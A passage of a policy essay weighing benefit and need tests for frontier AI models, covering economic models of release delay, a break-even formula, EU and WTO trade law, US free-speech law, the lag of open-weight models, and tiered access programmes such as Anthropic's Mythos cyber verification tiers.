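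An invented example shows why liability and compulsory testing work better together. A developer would earn $10 million from a product that has a one-in-ten chance of causing $200 million of damage, but it could pay at most $15 million in compensation. A $1 million test would show whether the product is harmful. With liability alone, the developer expects to make $8.5 million if it skips the test and $8 million if it runs it, so it skips it. With compulsory testing alone, it would learn that a product was harmful but could still earn $10 million by releasing it. With both, it would withhold a harmful product, because releasing it would bring in $10 million and lead to $15 million in compensation.

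Like the argument for precaution, this supports a safety test more than a need test, because it gives no reason to refuse a harmless product that resembles existing ones.

### Why the economists disagree

The models differ mainly in where information comes from. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, delay is useful because information arrives over time even if nobody adopts the technology. In Gans's, delay can be harmful because nobody learns about harms until people use the technology. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a small test can provide the information before most people are exposed. Gans treats such a test as learning without adoption, while Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, class it as learning by doing. Both descriptions are partly right, because the testers are real users but there are few of them.

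Delaying a frontier model's release gives staff time to test whether it helps someone make a pathogen, but its slow effects on people's skills appear only through use. The case for delay is stronger when people can download the model than when they can only use it through a company's website, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

Koh and Sanguanmoo combine learning by waiting with learning by doing. They assume that expansion is irreversible and that the company takes more risk than society would like. They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the company can expand in each period and changes as evidence arrives. A regulator might allow a million users this month and ten million next month if nothing goes wrong. They prove that such a limit gives the best worst-case result across the kinds of private information and preferences the company can have in their model.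 They also think that a well-known 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because continued development taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

### A break-even calculation

A regulator could make a rough comparison of the two kinds of mistake before starting a review. Delay pays when

p × r × H > d × b,

where p is the chance that releasing the model immediately leads to serious harm, r is the share of that risk the review removes, H is the loss if the harm happens, d is the length of the delay in months, and b is the benefit lost each month.

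Suppose there is a chance p of a $500 billion loss, and a review would cut that chance by 30 percent but delay deployment by six months. At $1 billion a month, the delay would cost users $6 billion. The review would prevent an expected loss of $150 billion multiplied by p, so it is worth the delay if p is above 4 percent. If existing models supply four fifths of the benefit, users lose $200 million a month and the break-even value of p falls to 0.8 percent.

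Delay also prevents less harm if criminals can use existing models instead. If they could cause four fifths of the expected harm that way, holding back the new model would prevent only a fifth as much. The effective value of r would fall from 30 percent to 6 percent, and the break-even chance would return to 4 percent.

| Situation | Benefit lost each month | Share of risk removed | Break-even chance of harm |
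|---|---|---|---|
| New model has no close substitute | $1 billion | 30% | 4% |
| Existing models supply four fifths of the benefit | $0.2 billion | 30% | 0.8% |
| Existing models supply four fifths of the benefit and the harm | $0.2 billion | 6% | 4% |
| No close substitute, and a weak review | $1 billion | 3% | 40% |

The last row shows why the quality of the review matters. A six-month review that checks paperwork causes the same delay as one that finds dangerous flaws, but the chance of harm must be ten times higher to justify the paperwork review.

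### What the formula leaves out

The formula represents harm as a sum of money that society could eventually earn back, which is wrong for deaths and for the permanent loss of control over a technology. Suppose the harm is the death of all eight billion people, and an official values each life at only $1 million. The six-month delay would then be worthwhile if the chance of extinction was above one in 400,000. Many people would refuse to put a price on extinction at all. But as Bostrom's surgery comparison showed, delaying a sufficiently beneficial AI could also cause deaths, and those would count against the delay.

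Irreversibility also makes delay more valuable, because a regulator can still approve a downloadable model next month but cannot recall it once it is released. If the regulator expects to learn something important soon, delay can be worthwhile even when immediate release looks slightly better on average.

But the formula ignores what people would learn by using the model, and it counts the delay to only one model. If a developer needed income or user data from one release to build the next, a six-month review could also delay every later model by six months. This would matter less if the developer could work on the next model during the review.

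A refusal under a need test has no fixed length, but it costs users less when competitors are close behind. If a rival will offer the same improvement in three months, and the refused model would have added $200 million of benefit a month, the refusal costs users about $600 million. The loss would be much larger if officials also refused the rival's model, or if the refused product was as far ahead of its alternatives as the first mobile phones were.

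### What did Anthropic's six-week delay buy?

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, by at least six weeks. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company wanted to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's parameters, and it moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reposted by StanislavKrym, 2026, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

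The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of future AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's research continues while pretraining is delayed. The group favours a much longer pause.

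It also measures how much time the delay gains, not how much safer the next model will be. If the engineers use the six weeks to stop a theft of the model, the benefit could be large even if the technology arrives only three days later. Outsiders cannot easily check this. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway.

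Delaying training is different from delaying release. Anthropic's customers kept all the models they already had, and if useful abilities arrive only three days late, they will lose about three days of benefit, or $100 million at $1 billion a month. Holding back a finished model for six weeks would cost them about $1.4 billion. Unlike delaying training, it would also leave a finished model that the developer could use internally and thieves could steal. But delaying release lets reviewers test the actual model instead of guessing what it will be able to do.

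In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes stopping AI development, partly because of its potential benefits, but wants developers to slow down. He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. This would delay that internal use but not necessarily public release. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

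In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are longer than the waits because the waits add up over several generations of models. But researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable, so the delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the danger.

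## Would a need test survive trade law, free-speech law and foreign competition?

A need test could probably survive European and world trade law if it were limited to dangerous models, but probably not if it blocked harmless models because people already had enough of them. In the United States, the test would need a clear statute, and courts might still strike it down as a restraint on speech. Foreign competition is a bigger obstacle, because anyone can download a model about as capable as the best closed models (those available only through their developers' services) were three months ago. A refusal by one country would therefore mostly delay access to that level of capability.

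### Why European law bans economic need tests

The European Union's Services Directive, *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), stops member states from protecting local shopkeepers by refusing a new supermarket on the ground that residents already have enough shops. Under Article 14(5), they cannot make a permit depend on case-by-case proof of "an economic need or market demand", on the new business's economic effects, or on how well it fits official economic plans. Article 14(6) keeps competitors out of individual decisions, so objections like those of Kentucky hospitals to their rivals would be unlawful in the industries that the directive covers.

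Article 14(5) exempts planning requirements that have no economic aim and serve an overriding public interest, such as public safety or health. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in a 2011 case about large shops in Catalonia. It rejected rules that tied permits to the effect on existing retailers, because it considered their aim purely economic.

A regulator that refused the invented coding model because it helps criminals could argue that it was protecting the public. But refusing a harmless writing assistant because writers could manage with the old one would mean applying the forbidden test. Even the first refusal carries some legal risk, because the exception mentions only "planning requirements", which may not include approval of an AI model, and because adding up benefits in dollars looks like an assessment of economic effects. The government would have a stronger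 case if it counted patients treated or attacks prevented and ignored sales.

Other articles would affect the design of a need test. Under Article 9, a state may require permission in advance only if nothing less restrictive would work, for example because inspection afterwards would come too late. That argument is strong for downloadable models. Article 10 requires criteria that are clear, objective and public in advance, so a state would have to define need, which Norway did not do for drugs. Under Article 13, an application normally counts as approved if the regulator doesn't answer in time, though a state can set a different rule if an overriding public interest justifies it.

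The directive binds member states and covers only providers established in one of them. France would probably have to follow it when regulating an American developer's Irish subsidiary, but not when regulating a company that served French users directly from China. The EU itself could add a need test to the AI Act, because a more specific EU law prevails over the directive. For medicines, by contrast, EU rules ended Norway's need clause.

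### What do world trade rules prohibit?

Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services, the main world agreement on services since 1995, each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) lists the sectors it will open to foreign suppliers. The WTO's *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2013), an introduction for officials, explains that in those sectors a country may not cap the number of suppliers, the value of their business, their output or their staff unless it reserved the right to. An economic needs test can be such a cap, and it can break the rules even if it treats domestic and foreign companies alike. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, has criticised the agreement's failure to define an economic needs test.

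Governments have more freedom to set safety standards than to impose a need test. The agreement recognises their right to regulate, and a safety licence is open to every company that qualifies. A need test is closer to a cap because it excludes qualified companies once the market has enough.

A dispute over online gambling shows how a refusal under a need test might fare. Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws that banned it, and in 2005 the WTO's appeals body ruled that a complete ban amounted to a quota of zero. The judges accepted that the United States could restrict gambling to protect public morals, but found that the government had not shown that it applied the same restrictions to domestic companies taking bets on horse races.

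A country that refused a foreign AI model could argue that it had to protect human life or its essential security. It would struggle to make that argument if it had approved an equally dangerous domestic model. A need test could easily produce this result, because the domestic model might have passed simply by applying first.

It is unclear how far these rules apply to AI. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, says it is unresolved whether generative AI is a good or a service, and favours treating it as a service. Commitments would then vary by country, since only 84 of the 141 national lists cover any computer services. In a thesis on AI and trade law, Soprana concludes that GATS covers AI policies that affect trade in services, but that its force depends partly on how officials classify the service and why they adopted the policy. *Compatibility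 of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) found potential conflicts between trade rules and even the AI Act's list of prohibited systems, which bans only particular uses.

WTO rules are harder to enforce than they look. The WTO's appeals body stopped taking cases in December 2019, after the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A country that loses a dispute can avoid a binding result by appealing, because there are no judges to hear the appeal.

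### Is refusing a model censorship?

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it reaches anyone. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold 2026), a paper from the advocacy group TechFreedom, argues that this protection should apply to AI, both because the public has a right to receive information whatever its source and because developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and guardrails. If courts accept either argument, a licence to release a chatbot would begin to resemble a licence to publish a newspaper.

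A benefit or need test would be more exposed to this objection than a safety test. In a 2010 case about videos of animal cruelty, the government asked the Supreme Court to decide whether speech deserved protection by weighing its value against its harm to society. The Court called the idea "startling and dangerous". The burden of proof is also a problem, because a need test makes the developer prove its case to the regulator. In 1965 the Court ruled that film censors must prove their case and get a judge's decision quickly.

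The government would reply that it was regulating a product or its conduct. This argument has some support in court. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that the output of the Character A.I. chatbot was speech. The judge treated the chatbot as a product and let liability claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

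A month later, in a case about computer files for 3D-printed guns, a federal appeals court held that code can be protected speech, but that the company Defense Distributed had not presented enough facts to show that its own code was expressive, as Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported. An AI developer might have the same difficulty with a model's parameters, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads. But people do read what a chatbot writes, so the developer would have a better argument about the outputs than a gun company has about a 3D-printed gun.

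Neither ruling settles whether a government may refuse to license a model. The answer could depend on what the regulator restricts. Breaking into a hospital's network is conduct rather than speech, even if a model does it by writing code, and a model that a company uses only for its own research has no public audience. The government's case would be weakest if it refused a chatbot because the country already had enough sources of political opinion.

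A duty to publish a benefit case raises a different problem because the government would be forcing the developer to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge found that California could probably require developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). Sokhansanj and Arnold still see a risk that courts will reject some state disclosure rules (*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, 2026).

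Requiring a benefit case is riskier under free-speech law than requiring a list of datasets, because a benefit case includes the developer's opinion. In 2024 an appeals court upheld a block on another California law, which required online businesses to report whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court objected that the law compelled companies to give opinions on a contested subject. A law that required test results and intended uses would therefore be safer than one that required a developer to argue that society needs its model.

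### Could an agency act without a new statute?

An American agency probably could not adopt a need test on its own authority. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make certain decisions of great economic and political significance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. Deciding which frontier models the country needs would almost certainly count as such a decision, and a general power to protect consumers or promote innovation would not be clear permission.

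The closest existing power belongs to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. It can act against a practice as unfair if the practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. This is a kind of benefit test, but the commission bears the burden of proof. It might sue over a particular release, but it would have trouble using that power to require every developer to prove a benefit before release. Export controls, which the government used against Fable 5, are meant for foreign access and national security, so they would be a poor basis for judging what Americans need.

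Congress could authorize a need test in fairly broad terms. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let regulators license radio stations according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The pending AI bills would not authorize a need test, because their grounds for blocking a model all concern danger.

Even with a broad mandate, the agency would still have to write the standards, which is the hardest part. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, describes how difficult it is to write licensing standards that do not depend on how people will use a system, and advises against creating a new AI super-agency. If Congress left need undefined, companies would ask judges to overturn refusals as arbitrary, and the agency would have little basis for defending them.

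### How far behind are downloadable models?

Open-weight models have parameters that anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, with 337 points on an index of many tests. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

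The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November, and it will grow until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. By that date Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368 points, which no open-weight model has matched. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the best existing systems may be longer.

Other estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Public tests may also understate the lag. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Even the best average is only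 a rough guide for a regulator worried about one dangerous ability, because open-weight models may catch up sooner in hacking than in biology.

### What would a refusal achieve?

If the lag is four months, refusing to approve a closed model delays public access to its abilities by about four months. Software companies could use that time to fix flaws the model had found. The delay might be slightly longer than the usual lag, because rivals often train their models on the outputs of public ones and could not do so with a model that was never released.

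The time gained by refusing a model depends on its safeguards as well as its abilities. Suppose a closed model is the best at hacking, but its filters redirect hacking requests to a weaker model. If the filters work, a criminal is better off with a downloadable model such as GLM 5.3, which has already built working attacks on Firefox. Refusing the closed model would then take it away from honest users but hardly affect the criminal. A refusal achieves the most when the model is unfiltered or its developer plans to publish the parameters.

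A regulator could also try to restrict downloadable models by forbidding domestic developers to publish parameters and domestic cloud companies to run banned models for customers. This would deter businesses, which have contracts and reputations to protect, but a criminal could download a banned model from a foreign website and run it on rented computers abroad. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

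### Can a large market set the terms?

Foreign developers often accept a large market's rules because they want its customers. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The maximum fine for breaking its rules on these models is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that gives its model away and has no European customers has much less to lose by ignoring these rules than one that sells subscriptions to European banks.

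Much of the harm would remain even if everyone in the market complied fully. A drug refused in Norway cannot injure Norwegians who never take it, but someone abroad can still use a refused AI model to help attack a Norwegian hospital.

The invented coding model shows how much this matters. Worldwide it adds $20 million of benefit and $30 million of harm a year. Suppose a country has a share *m* of the world's users, criminals and victims, and criminals choose their victims without regard to borders. If the country refuses the model while everyone else allows it, it loses 20*m* million dollars of benefit. The harm to its own residents falls by only 30*m*² million, because foreign criminals still have the model. The refusal pays only if

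30*m*² > 20*m*,

which requires *m* to be above two thirds. A country with 5 percent of the world's users would give up $1 million of benefit to prevent $75,000 of harm at home. It would also prevent $1.4 million of harm to foreigners, so a regulator that counted them equally would still refuse the model, but voters might not thank it.

The developer's home country has more power than a large importer. The United States can stop an American company from releasing a model anywhere, which prevents all the harm until a foreign rival catches up. But the country would bear most of the commercial loss, and its government would worry about customers moving to Chinese models.

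### Would other governments join in?

If enough countries applied the same test, their combined share could exceed the two thirds in the example. So far the major powers have discussed safety and human control. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In its account, China called for AI to remain under human control (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

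These talks could lead to a shared safety test, since both governments would benefit if neither country's companies released a model that helped terrorists make a pathogen. A shared need test is much less likely. China is very unlikely to accept that a Chinese model was unnecessary because an American one did the same job, and each government may regard having its own frontier models as a need in itself. A national regulator could still use an incident channel to learn whether a model it had refused was causing harm elsewhere.

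Britain's Manchester Compact offers slightly more support, though it is still only a proposal. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments could base a common format for benefit cases on the provisions for independent checks and beneficial use. But they could promise to encourage beneficial uses without agreeing to refuse models that have none.

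A binding treaty would also have to deal with countries that stayed out. The Montreal Protocol did this by banning its members from importing ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members, which gave outsiders a reason to join. Customs officers would have no comparable way to stop people from downloading models from non-members.

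## Which forms of the requirement could be applied to frontier models?

Governments could soon require developers to publish a benefit case for every frontier model, and require users to give a reason before they can use its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic already asks something similar of users of its Mythos models. A regulator could also require a benefit case only above a certain level of risk, provided it could test for dangerous abilities itself. Need tests for particular high-risk uses are practical too, and some already exist. A need test for every frontier release probably isn't practical, because the model could lose its lead over rivals before the review ends.

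The table lists these designs from weakest to strongest. The times are rough estimates, except for need-based access, where they follow Anthropic's own targets.

| Design | Who files what | Who checks it | Time | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published benefit case, no veto | The developer publishes a case with each release | Journalists, customers and rivals | No wait | Nobody can refuse, though a regulator could fine a developer for a missing or false case |
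| Benefit case above a risk threshold | The developer submits a case for a risky model | A regulator with an independent assessor | One to three months | The developer adds safeguards, narrows access or withholds the model |
| Need-based access | Each user proves identity and purpose | The developer, with officials for the most dangerous work | Two days to several weeks | The user keeps the filtered version and can reapply |
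| Need test for high-risk uses | The hospital, police force or company that wants the system | A sector regulator or judge | Hours in an emergency, otherwise months | The use is banned, but the model stays on sale |
| Need test for every release | The developer compares its model with every rival | A regulator | Six months or more | Users have to make do with existing models |

### Copying the safety case

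Developers could build a benefit case in the same way as a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace safety cases to industries such as energy and transport. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that companies were following fixed design rules without thinking through what could go wrong. In a safety case, the developer states an objective, presents evidence, explains why it shows that the system meets the objective, and specifies the conditions under which the argument holds. Someone else reviews the case before a board or regulator decides. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument succeeds.

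In a benefit case, the developer would replace the objective with a claim about benefit. Suppose it wants to give 200 hospital security teams a new model that finds software flaws. It claims the model will prevent more damage to these hospitals than the best model they already have. Its evidence is a trial in which teams with the new model found 1,000 serious flaws, while similar teams with the old one found 700. Its argument is that hospitals will fix the extra flaws and so suffer fewer attacks.

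The argument fails if the hospitals have time to fix only 600 flaws, because both groups then have more than they can handle. The new model adds little in that case unless it finds worse flaws or helps to fix them. This is a realistic problem. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that organisations using Claude Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck. A developer that cited only the 10,000 flaws would show what its model can do without showing that it had made anybody safer.

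Critics say safety cases create false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A benefit case would be even easier to pad, since its author can choose which benefits to discuss. A reviewer could counter this by listing the ways the claim might be false and requiring the developer to answer each one.

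### Publishing a case without needing permission

Requiring developers only to publish their benefit cases would be the easiest design to introduce, because no official would have to decide how much benefit was enough. It would also be the easiest to satisfy with vague statements. In 2018 Google promised to proceed with materially risky AI only where it believed that "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this a very vague threshold that depends on how Google applies it.

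Legislators could make the design more useful by requiring developers to predict their models' benefits. A developer might predict that its model will cut the time nurses spend on notes by 20 percent within a year, and would then have to report the actual figure in its next benefit case. After a few releases, outsiders would know which developers' predictions to believe. However, a developer with a very weak benefit case could still release a dangerous model, so this design would need a separate safety test.

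### What can a risk threshold decide?

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used in training, which officials can measure early but which predicts danger poorly. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, and a risk threshold on how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

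Two limits on risk would suit a requirement that developers justify a model by its benefits. Below the lower limit, where most models would fall, the developer could release its model without making a case for its benefits. Between the limits, the regulator would weigh the benefits against the risk. Above the upper limit, the regulator would refuse the model whatever its benefits.

It is hard to tell where a model falls. Suppose a model can be released freely if the yearly risk of an accident or attack that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in 10 million, needs a benefit case if the risk is between that and one in 100,000, and is refused if the risk is higher. A developer estimates its model's risk at one in a million but admits the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The true risk could then be anywhere from one in 100 million to one in 10,000, a range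 that includes all three outcomes.

Koessler and colleagues advise companies to base most decisions on capability thresholds and to use risk thresholds mainly to help set them. A regulator could apply such a threshold by requiring a benefit case for any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. The regulator could test for this ability itself.

Before legislators set a safety threshold, they must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much developers should have to spend on safeguards, and how to handle uncertainty. Benefits therefore influence even a pure safety threshold, but legislators weigh them once, before any particular company is waiting for a decision. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set these thresholds.

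A refusal should also identify which part of the case failed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter of 12 June gave no specific details of its security concern, so the company had to work out what officials wanted fixed. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. With written reasons, a developer could reapply with stronger filters or offer the model to fewer people.

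### Who got access to Mythos?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that the company did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic chose the first users itself. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access because they build or maintain critical software. The think tank IAPS, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), described the programme as limiting Mythos to a few major technology companies.

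On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and health care. It chose organisations where an attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a measure of need, though a small hospital could need help just as badly without reaching that figure. New partners also had to meet security requirements.

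A week later, Anthropic released the filtered Fable 5 to the public, less than three months after it had thought no existing safeguards were good enough (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Existing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, but the export-control order soon cut off everyone's access. When officials relented, they first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to around 100 US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, about three weeks after imposing them (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

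Nationality still affected who got access. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1, the September version, went only to a set of US organisations while the company and the government worked on wider access. A German water company may need to find flaws in its software as much as an American one does, so this restriction was based more on whom the government trusted than on who needed the model.

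Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of the three tiers described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the November model is available through this programme and a separate one for life scientists.

| Tier | Permitted work | What applicants must show | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
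| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Identity, the work they do, basic security measures | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and attack tools | Professional evidence, such as an accreditation, and stricter security | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test these systems, and what they cannot do with Red Team Access | Up to 25 | None |

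Anthropic applies something like a full need test only at its top access tier, where applicants must explain why the tier below is not enough. At the lower tiers, it mainly checks who the applicants are and what they do. The company reviews applications for the top tier with the US government. Red Team applications were taking more than two weeks because of high demand, but applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use that tier while they wait.

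A stricter requirement would also limit Mythos 5.2 to teams whose work the less capable Opus 5.5 could not do well enough. On one of Anthropic's hacking tests, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 67.6 percent. The programme varies the safeguards by tier but includes both models in every tier.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for biologists. Its *Trusted access for biology research* limits customers to beneficial research that their institution has authorised and that they described in an approved application. The permitted purposes include vaccine development and supervised teaching. Applicants therefore have to show a legitimate purpose, but they don't have to show that society has a shortage of vaccines or biology teaching.

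### How restricted access can fail

Even a perfect review of applications would not stop people who gain access without applying. A few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They reportedly used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems.

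Mistakes also multiply as a programme grows. In June Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced defensive tools. Suppose 200,000 apply, including 1,000 criminals. If reviewers catch 95 percent of the criminals but wrongly refuse 5 percent of everyone else, they will admit 50 criminals and turn away 9,950 honest applicants. A company choosing 200 well-known partners by hand is unlikely to admit any criminals.

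One solution is to give people a model's results without giving them access to the model. In August, Anthropic began letting business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code for flaws and suggest repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is much lower when users cannot instruct the model directly. A small town could then get its software repaired without proving that it employs security professionals. This works for tasks with a predictable result, such as a patch, but would be of little use to a biologist who doesn't yet know what question to ask.

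Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the decisions. It earns money from the customers it admits, and two of the original partners, Amazon and Google, are investors. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, but must apply to Anthropic again. The company has suggested that an independent body bringing together businesses and governments might eventually be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing.

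Even a well-run programme gives defenders only a temporary head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A defender who waits three months for approval could lose up to half of that head start.

### Testing a use or testing every release

A need test for high-risk uses would require the organisation that wants to use AI to justify that use, as the EU's rules on live facial recognition do. Suppose an electricity company wants an AI agent to switch parts of the grid on and off. The company would tell the energy regulator what the agent would do, why ordinary software could not do it, and how engineers would take over if the agent failed. If the regulator refused, engineers would keep running the grid, and everyone else could still use the underlying model.

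The electricity company could evade the test by calling the agent an adviser while telling its engineers to accept every recommendation. The regulator would therefore need to inspect how people actually use the system. It would also need a clear list of high-risk uses, because applying the test to every spreadsheet in the control room would overwhelm the regulator.

A need test for every frontier release would overwhelm a regulator much sooner. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. If a six-month review of Fable 5 had begun on its release date, and Anthropic had been allowed to release its successors on schedule, officials would still have been reviewing Fable 5 when Fable 5.2 came out.

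Suppose five developers each submit six models a year. With six-month reviews, the regulator would have 15 applications open at any time, and each approval could change the comparator for the other 14. Officials could freeze the comparator, which would mean approving some redundant models, or review applications in batches, which would make finished models wait. Established firms could use these delays against newcomers. The regulator could reduce its workload by testing only new classes of ability, but the rule would then no longer be a need test for every release. Anthropic similarly suggests that one risk analysis could cover a broad category of models.

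### Can a staged release supply the evidence?

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages in 2019. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, said at the time that the staging was not particularly useful because others could easily replicate the work. Staging is more useful when rivals are months behind and the developer knows what it wants to learn.

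A staged release can reveal common effects quickly. When Fable 5 came out, its filters sent requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but sometimes those requests were harmless. By September, Anthropic had cut false alarms from the cybersecurity filters by 60 percent. A regulator could similarly require a developer to measure how much time the first 1,000 users save, and to state in advance how much would justify admitting more users.

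Rare harms are much harder to detect. If none of 1,000 users causes serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, 100 million users would include 300,000 who caused serious harm. The rate among the public could be higher still, because developers usually vet the first users. A smooth first stage can therefore show that a model is useful long before there is enough evidence that it is safe.

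### Expiry dates, emergencies and outside judges

Norway reassessed drugs every five years, but an AI approval based on need might have to expire within six months. It could also expire when the model changes. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues allow for a certain amount of improvement after release, such as a year of better prompting and tools, and require a new case once the model exceeds it. If an approval expired because a better model had arrived, existing users should probably have time to switch, since a hospital cannot replace its software immediately. Users might have to stop at once if the approval expired because of a new danger.

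A regulator could grant temporary access when a need is too urgent to wait for a review. During an epidemic, for example, it could let named laboratories use a restricted biology model for 30 days while it considered their full application. The permission should end automatically unless officials renew it, and the model should still stay within the upper risk limit. Without these conditions, developers could avoid review by repeatedly calling the same problem an emergency.

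An independent assessor should check both ordinary and emergency cases. Anthropic thinks third parties should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. But if developers could choose and pay their own assessors, an assessor who rejected a developer's case might not be hired again. The regulator could avoid this by assigning assessors from a pool and charging every developer a fee.

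Citizen panels would be too slow to judge each model, but they could advise on the limits in advance. A panel might meet once a year to discuss how much extra risk of cyberattacks people should accept in return for faster medical research. Assessors would estimate the risk and the speed, and ministers would decide whether to follow the panel's advice. The panel would also be less vulnerable to lobbying if its members did not know which company's model would come next.

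The regulator should apply the safety test before it reads the case for the model's benefits. Checking need first, as Norway did, might save work, but the safety reviewers would then start each review knowing that their colleagues had already found the model valuable.

### Models that never leave the company

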